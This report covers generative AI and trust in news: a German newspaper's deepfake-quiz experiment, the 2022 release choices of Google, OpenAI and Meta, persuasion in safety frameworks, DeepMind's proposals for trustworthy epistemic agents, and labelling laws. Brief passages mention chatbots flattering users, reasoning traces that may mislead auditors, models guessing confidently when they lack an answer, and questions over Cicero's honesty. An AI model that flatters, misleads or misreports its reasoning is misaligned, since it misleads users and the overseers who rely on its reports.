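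*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned online quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was made by AI. The other asked where real news pictures had been taken, which didn't draw attention to AI.

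Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. In the other quiz they got 88% right. Taking the AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, although readers were already very concerned.

The quiz also slightly lowered trust in every outlet on the list, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 from 2.91, as if one reader in fifty had lowered their rating by one step. In an earlier version of the paper, Campante and colleagues (2025) estimated the general fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, but the newer estimate is about half that. Relative to the spread of people's answers, trust fell by similar amounts for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild and social media. This result is closer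 to the second warning in the table than to the first, because the quiz made readers slightly more doubtful without making them much better at telling sources apart.

Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues could link survey answers to website data for about 6,000 people. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 2.5% more visits a day than the comparison group. By the third week, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in cancellations lasted longer. After five months, roughly 3% of those who took the AI quiz had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with roughly 4% of the comparison group.

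### Why trust fell while use rose

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information and treat each outlet as a noisy signal of the truth. Let $v_p$ be the amount of noise in the newspaper and $v_s$ the larger amount in a social media feed. AI fakes add noise $\Delta$ to the feed. The newspaper has editors who catch some of them, so it gains only $\alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The newspaper's advantage is then

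$$(v_s + \Delta) - (v_p + \alpha\Delta) = (v_s - v_p) + (1-\alpha)\Delta.$$

Both sources have become less accurate, so readers can reasonably trust both less. But the newspaper's advantage has grown by $(1-\alpha)\Delta$, so they can also reasonably rely on the newspaper more. Similarly, someone who learns that the whole town's water may be contaminated might trust bottled water a little less and still buy more of it.

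Some details fit this account. The extra visits came from readers going directly to the newspaper, not through social media. Visits to sports articles, where people care less about being misled, didn't rise. The effects on visits and cancellations appeared mainly among readers who had found the quiz hard, but difficulty wasn't randomly assigned, so these readers may have differed in other ways.

The trust ratings support the model less well. If readers had concluded that the newspaper was now much better than the alternatives, its lead over them should have grown noticeably. Its lead over Bild and Instagram grew by only about 0.03 points on the three-point scale, and its lead over TikTok hardly changed. Alternatively, the quiz may have worked as an advertisement. The Süddeutsche Zeitung had just shown its readers that it understood a problem they couldn't solve, and they may have appreciated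 that. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the same newspaper provided both the warning and the remedy.

For trusted outlets, the result is encouraging but modest. Campante and colleagues, one of whom works for the newspaper, estimate that better retention is worth €456,000 a year, or about €1.60 for each of its roughly 285,000 online subscribers. The estimate is based on about 35 fewer cancellations among some 3,000 people who took the AI quiz. Readers also didn't say they would pay more for news, although the model predicts that trustworthy outlets could charge higher prices.

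After the AI quiz, heavy readers visited the newspaper more often, but light readers did not. People who trust no newspaper might stop following the news when social media looks less reliable, because they have no obvious alternative. The study included only 1,004 non-subscribers, so nearly all of its evidence concerns people who had already chosen a reliable source.

The changes in attitude may not last either. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample and found no significant longer-run effect on concern or trust. The survey was large enough to rule out an increase in concern like the original one. It provides weaker evidence about trust, because the original falls were so small and trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung averaged 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no room for it to rise.

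### Pictures and text

The quiz used photographs, but the critics of 2022 were worried about text, and people may react differently to the two. A photograph used to be fairly good evidence by itself, so discovering that anyone can generate one is unsettling. Everybody already knew that a person could type a false sentence, and careful readers judged written reports by who had published them, so learning that machines can write convincing articles might shake their trust less. But politicians in the liar's dividend experiments found written reports easier to discredit than video, so trust in text may have been more fragile from the start.

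There is less evidence on text than on images. Toff and Simon (2023) ran a survey experiment with actual AI-generated journalism, but they studied how the public responds when news organisations use the technology, not how people respond to learning that strangers can fake a news story. The German team's next trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, was much larger, with about 150,000 subscribers in September 2025, but it also studied deepfakes.

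A version of the quiz with written articles would test the critics' prediction more directly. Readers would see one article by a reporter and one invented by a model, and try to tell them apart. Researchers could compare how much each group trusted particular true and false stories, and which sources they visited over the following months. The study would need to include people who don't subscribe to any newspaper, since they are the most likely to decide that nothing is worth believing.

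## How Google, OpenAI and Meta decided what to release

The developers of language models decide who gets to use them, and in 2022 three companies chose differently. Google let a few people try LaMDA under close control, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, and Meta published Galactica with open weights, so that anyone could download the trained model and alter it. Each choice had a serious argument for it. Google has since abandoned its approach, Meta has wavered on open release, and OpenAI has mostly kept its approach.

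### Access, safeguards and warnings in 2022

All three companies admitted in public that language models get facts wrong. They differed in what they did about it.

| | LaMDA (Google) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Galactica (Meta) | Cicero (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who got access | Small groups, on request | Anyone, free | Anyone, for three days | 82 league players, unknowingly |
| Main safeguards | Safety fine-tuning, search tool, structured demos | Training on human feedback | Filter for sensitive topics | Filters on outgoing messages |
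| What users heard | Models often struggle with facts | Answers may sound plausible and be wrong | Warnings about hallucination, beside bold promotion | A general notice about AI research, the rest afterwards |
| What outsiders could study | A technical paper | Answers to their own questions | Paper, code and trained model | Paper and code, with game data on application |
| Response to trouble | Google rejected Lemoine's claims and went ahead with a small trial | OpenAI left it online and collected reports | Meta closed the demo but left the model available | Meta's team defended its honesty |

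Meta did not respond to failures consistently. In August 2022 it released the chatbot BlenderBot and left it online after it made racist comments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Three months later it took down the Galactica demo after three days. Meta's Yann LeCun said BlenderBot had bored people because Meta made it safe. In response, an early 2023 TIME article argued that BlenderBot's safety features were crude and ineffective, and that ChatGPT had proved people wanted safe AI.

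### Google's reasons for waiting

About a week after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its lead. Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo. Dean added that the models competitors had released sometimes "make stuff up".

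The best argument for this policy is that a false answer does more harm when it comes from a source people already trust. Someone who is told the wrong dose of a medicine by an unknown start-up's experiment may check it elsewhere, but many people would check it on Google. A chatbot also gives one answer, whereas a search page offers several sources to compare. A former Google researcher told The Washington Post that the company did not want responsibility for single answers. In the small trial of LaMDA, users followed structured scenarios instead of chatting freely, which let Google observe some failures while exposing few people to them.

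The main objection to Google's caution is that the company was protecting its reputation rather than the public. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company dismissed her, said Google was slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. She thought it might take the risk if ChatGPT threatened its main business. Staff also complained that Google held back technology for fear of bad publicity. A company that fears embarrassment will work hard to prevent racist output, which makes headlines, but has less reason to worry about a plausible wrong date that nobody notices.

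Google's caution applied only to the chatbot that people could see. Dean said at the same meeting that Google had so far used language models "under the covers" in its products. One of these was BERT, an early language model that Google used to improve its search results. In a December 2022 essay for WIRED, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, who study the harms of AI systems, described what happened when someone searched for how to handle a seizure. Google's answer recommended things that one should not do, such as holding the person down, and the user had no warning that a language model was involved.

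### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases a model after dealing with the risks it can predict, watches what people do with it and then improves it. Supporters argue that this is the only way to assess real harms.

Some arithmetic shows why they have a point. Suppose that a dangerous kind of answer comes up once in 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a trial of 5,000 conversations is

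$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.39,$$

so the developer will probably miss it. A million conversations would produce about 100 examples. The public learns too. Few people outside the field knew about hallucination when Galactica appeared, and within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch Stack Overflow had a rule against pasting in its answers.

But those 100 examples also mean that 100 people got the dangerous answer, and OpenAI learns of these failures only if somebody notices them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that OpenAI's advantage came from years of public feedback, such as users giving a bad answer a "thumbs down". Such feedback can catch insults, which users recognize at once, but not invented references that they take to be real. Critics in 2022 were mostly worried about failures that users can't see, which feedback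 is less suited to correcting. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the start-up Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30% when his company first applied user feedback, but people can also spend longer with a chatbot because it flatters them.

TIME argued that ChatGPT succeeded where Meta failed mostly because OpenAI had cared about filtering out toxic output, while Meta had done far less. The difference in training was real, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT stayed online and Galactica did not. Birhane and Raji compared ChatGPT's text about crushed porcelain with Galactica's paper on crushed glass, and it was just as absurd. Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for writing science, and scientists judged it by that standard, whereas OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview. A Google employee also suggested that the public saw OpenAI as newer and with "fewer sins to pay for".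 TIME conceded that OpenAI's work was only a start and that misinformation remained unsolved.

Birhane and Raji agree that a wide range of people must test a model before anyone can know its weaknesses, but they object to a company leaving that work to the public. After ChatGPT produced racist and misogynist text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked users to help improve it. Birhane and Raji call this unpaid labour and say it falls most heavily on the people such text harms. They want developers to document, analyse and curate their training data before release. They also point out that developers take credit for a model's successes but blame its failures on users or society, even though they could have built something different.

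They conclude that a product should not be widely released if it can't meet the expectations of those most likely to be harmed. Taken literally, this might rule out any general-purpose chatbot, since some group will always find a serious failure that no test predicted. The argument about responsibility holds without such a strict standard. A company can pay its testers, publish their findings, take responsibility for the remaining errors and still learn from public use.

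### Open weights and independent research

The best argument for Meta's policy is the outside research it made possible. Because Meta had published Cicero's code, an outside team could test the company's claims about Cicero's honesty. Nobody outside Google could do anything similar with LaMDA. Researchers in the British study of political persuasion were able to retrain Llama models only because Meta had released the parameters. Researchers will also be able to test the same downloaded model in ten years' time, whereas Google changed its AI search answers while outsiders were studying them.

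The argument is weaker for Galactica, because finding its flaws did not require open weights. Critics found its errors through the public demonstration, and the most informative figures on its invented references came from Meta's own paper.

The main objection to an open release is that nobody can undo it. In Scientific American, Marcus wrote that it was too late to contain Galactica. Meta had published the model and its method, so anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the work, and the start-up Stability.AI was already considering its own version. His point about the method also applies to Google, whose paper on LaMDA described how to build the system. He also thought ChatGPT was about as capable as Galactica of producing nonsense, which suggests that withdrawing Galactica would not have achieved much anyway.

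Open weights add a further risk because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see how people use the model or cut off their access. This matters less if propagandists only want more text, since they are mostly short of readers. It would matter more if they ran accounts that held long, persuasive conversations.

### What competition changed

In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* attributed OpenAI's early lead to having little to lose, and predicted that Google's and Meta's restraint would weaken. Google had already declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, and Meta employees had written memos urging faster approval of AI projects.

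In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and Bard's mistakes drew ridicule. Google opened it to the public in the United States and Britain the next month, and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. In May 2024 the company began showing all its American users single AI-written answers above the ordinary results in its search engine, the product whose reputation it had wanted to protect. This came within 18 months of ChatGPT's launch and bore out Gebru's prediction.

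Meta continued to release its Llama models openly but became less sure about doing so. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a possible retreat. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it appeared in April 2026, a change of strategy according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Zuckerberg promised to add open models to the Muse family later (Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026)). In August he argued in another essay that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" to billions of people and not reserved for a few (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg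 manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026)).

In 2025, Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for being careful about releasing models. Meta had also begun spending billions of dollars to catch up with its rivals, which gave it a good commercial reason not to give a model away, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two motives apart.

OpenAI still releases its models widely and writes that it needs to "iteratively deploy" them while preventing serious harm. Its public rulebook, the Model Spec, sets out how the models should behave. The 2024 version ranks the possible responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

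Under that ranking, a model should give no answer rather than a wrong one, yet OpenAI's newest models still guess often. The ranking may be part of the reason, because it orders the outcomes without specifying how much worse one is than another. The confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues recommend would specify this.

### Whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track in new models, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

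OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion off its list of dangers because it doesn't meet all five criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. To be listed, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. "New" means that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also writes that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It now relies on the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

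Damage to shared knowledge would almost certainly fail to meet such criteria, however large it became. If chatbots slowly convinced several million parents that a safe vaccine was dangerous, the harm would build up over years, through separate decisions by people who might have heard the same claim elsewhere. No single event would mark it, and propagandists had been spreading the claim long before 2021. The criteria are reasonable for deciding when to halt a launch, but a slower harm that doesn't meet them isn't necessarily small.

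Outsiders were divided over OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or handling it through its ordinary usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay" with the removal. He added that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for further research.

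OpenAI addressed persuasion again in a later document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI defines tiers of capability and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. For manipulation, it has no tiers yet and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

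In September 2025, Google announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google must then show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before launching the model externally.

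OpenAI's preference for monitoring fits the evidence on influence operations, whose success has depended on followers and friendly editors that laboratory tests don't include. It fits the evidence on ordinary conversation much less well. In the British persuasion study, a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but less accurate. A test before release could have caught this, but a search for propagandists would not have, because none were involved. Google's threshold, which requires severe harm, might also have missed it. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

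### What Google DeepMind's researchers propose

In March 2026 a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published a much broader set of proposals, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They define an epistemic agent as a system that pursues knowledge without continuous human direction and changes what people know. A program that researches a market overnight and publishes a report would be one. The definition applies whether or not the program believes or understands anything.

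The first of the paper's three requirements for such an agent is proven competence in a field before wide deployment, including the ability to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. Tests would have to be dynamic. For example, an agent that learns of the election of a new pope should also update its information about the Church's positions.

An agent's claims should also be open to refutation. If it tells a voter that registration closes on 5 October, it should be able to name the official page it used, explain how it weighed a conflicting website, and state what would make the answer wrong, such as a recent court ruling. The voter or an auditor could then check the answer. The agent should also behave as an honest expert would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and changing its conclusions when the evidence changes.

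The team acknowledges several obstacles. A model's written reasoning may be a plausible story that it produced after reaching its answer, so an audit trail made from it could mislead. The mere presence of a detailed explanation can also increase misplaced confidence. Helpfulness can conflict with accuracy, for example when someone who sincerely wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat would like a sympathetic account of it without constant corrections. The team suggests supplying the scientific context by default and leaving the user in control, except for a small set of limits that no user can change.

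Under other proposals, agents would carry cryptographic credentials identifying their developer and version, and would log their exchanges with one another. This could help with the problem of many apparent sources repeating a single one, which is familiar from the Pravda network. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked material, as a reference for humans and machines. Public bodies would decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and developers would publicly log retractions of false outputs.

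Several of these ideas address specific weaknesses in the evidence so far. For instance, a sanctuary would preserve the original data that prevents model collapse. But the paper reports no trial of any of the ideas, and Google doesn't have to follow it in its products. It is also unclear who would pay for the sanctuaries or settle disputes about what belongs in them.

### Labels on machine-written text

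Laws on labelling are further along than the DeepMind team's credentials. Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden marks in the files that contain it. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, and developers must make their systems' output detectable by machines. The Act as adopted in 2024 set both duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks. California's AI Transparency Act, postponed from January, took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text.

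The European rule has a large exception, since publishers need not disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This is sensible when an editor checks every fact, but it could also excuse a small newspaper whose editor skims an article before posting it. Small papers seem to need the rule most, because in the United States a larger share of their articles is machine-written than at big papers, and disclosure is rare.

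Text is also hard to label. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, a coalition whose standard attaches a signed record of origin to a file, but the record is lost when someone copies the text out of the file. The DeepMind team adds that existing tools can't handle untagged AI content, and that tracking authorship more thoroughly could help governments with surveillance. Even a perfect label would identify only the text's origin, so it would appear on a biologist's accurate paper with machine-corrected grammar but not on a lie typed by hand.

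### The Paris Call

OpenAI signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI, on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), which lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also includes OpenAI but not Google or Meta.

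Developers who signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety. Hugging Face and Mistral, both closely associated with open models, signed, so support for open weights can't by itself explain why Meta didn't. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

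The signatures have limited bearing on public knowledge, because the declaration concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and mentions neither misinformation nor the accuracy of answers. Google and Meta have also joined OpenAI in earlier voluntary agreements. All three signed the AI Elections Accord (Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*) and made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 (The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024)).

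### Whether policy predicts outcomes

Release policy does not seem to determine how well a company's systems serve the public, because the three developers rank differently on different tests. A reader could therefore find support for almost any policy by choosing the right test. OpenAI's model gave the most accurate answers in the voting audit of June 2026, with Google's second and Meta's well behind. Google's Gemini had by far the most problems in the European broadcasters' audit of news answers. OpenAI's newest models often guess when they lack the answer, while two of Google's recent models rarely do.

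Even if the companies ranked in the same order by caution and by accuracy, that would prove little, because two rankings of three companies match by chance one time in six. The companies and their products also differed in ways other than policy. Galactica was a tool for scientists that didn't use retrieval, ChatGPT was a general assistant, and Cicero played one board game. Google had a search business to protect and Meta had social networks, while OpenAI had little to lose and wanted to become better known. Any of these differences could explain what happened to the products. The companies' policies have also changed so much since 2022 that it isn't obvious which version to credit or blame for a result in 2026.

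The companies' policies also affected one another. To compare fairly how withholding and releasing a chatbot turned out, researchers would have needed Google to keep withholding its own after OpenAI released one. But Google remained cautious only until a competitor offered the public something better, and it announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.
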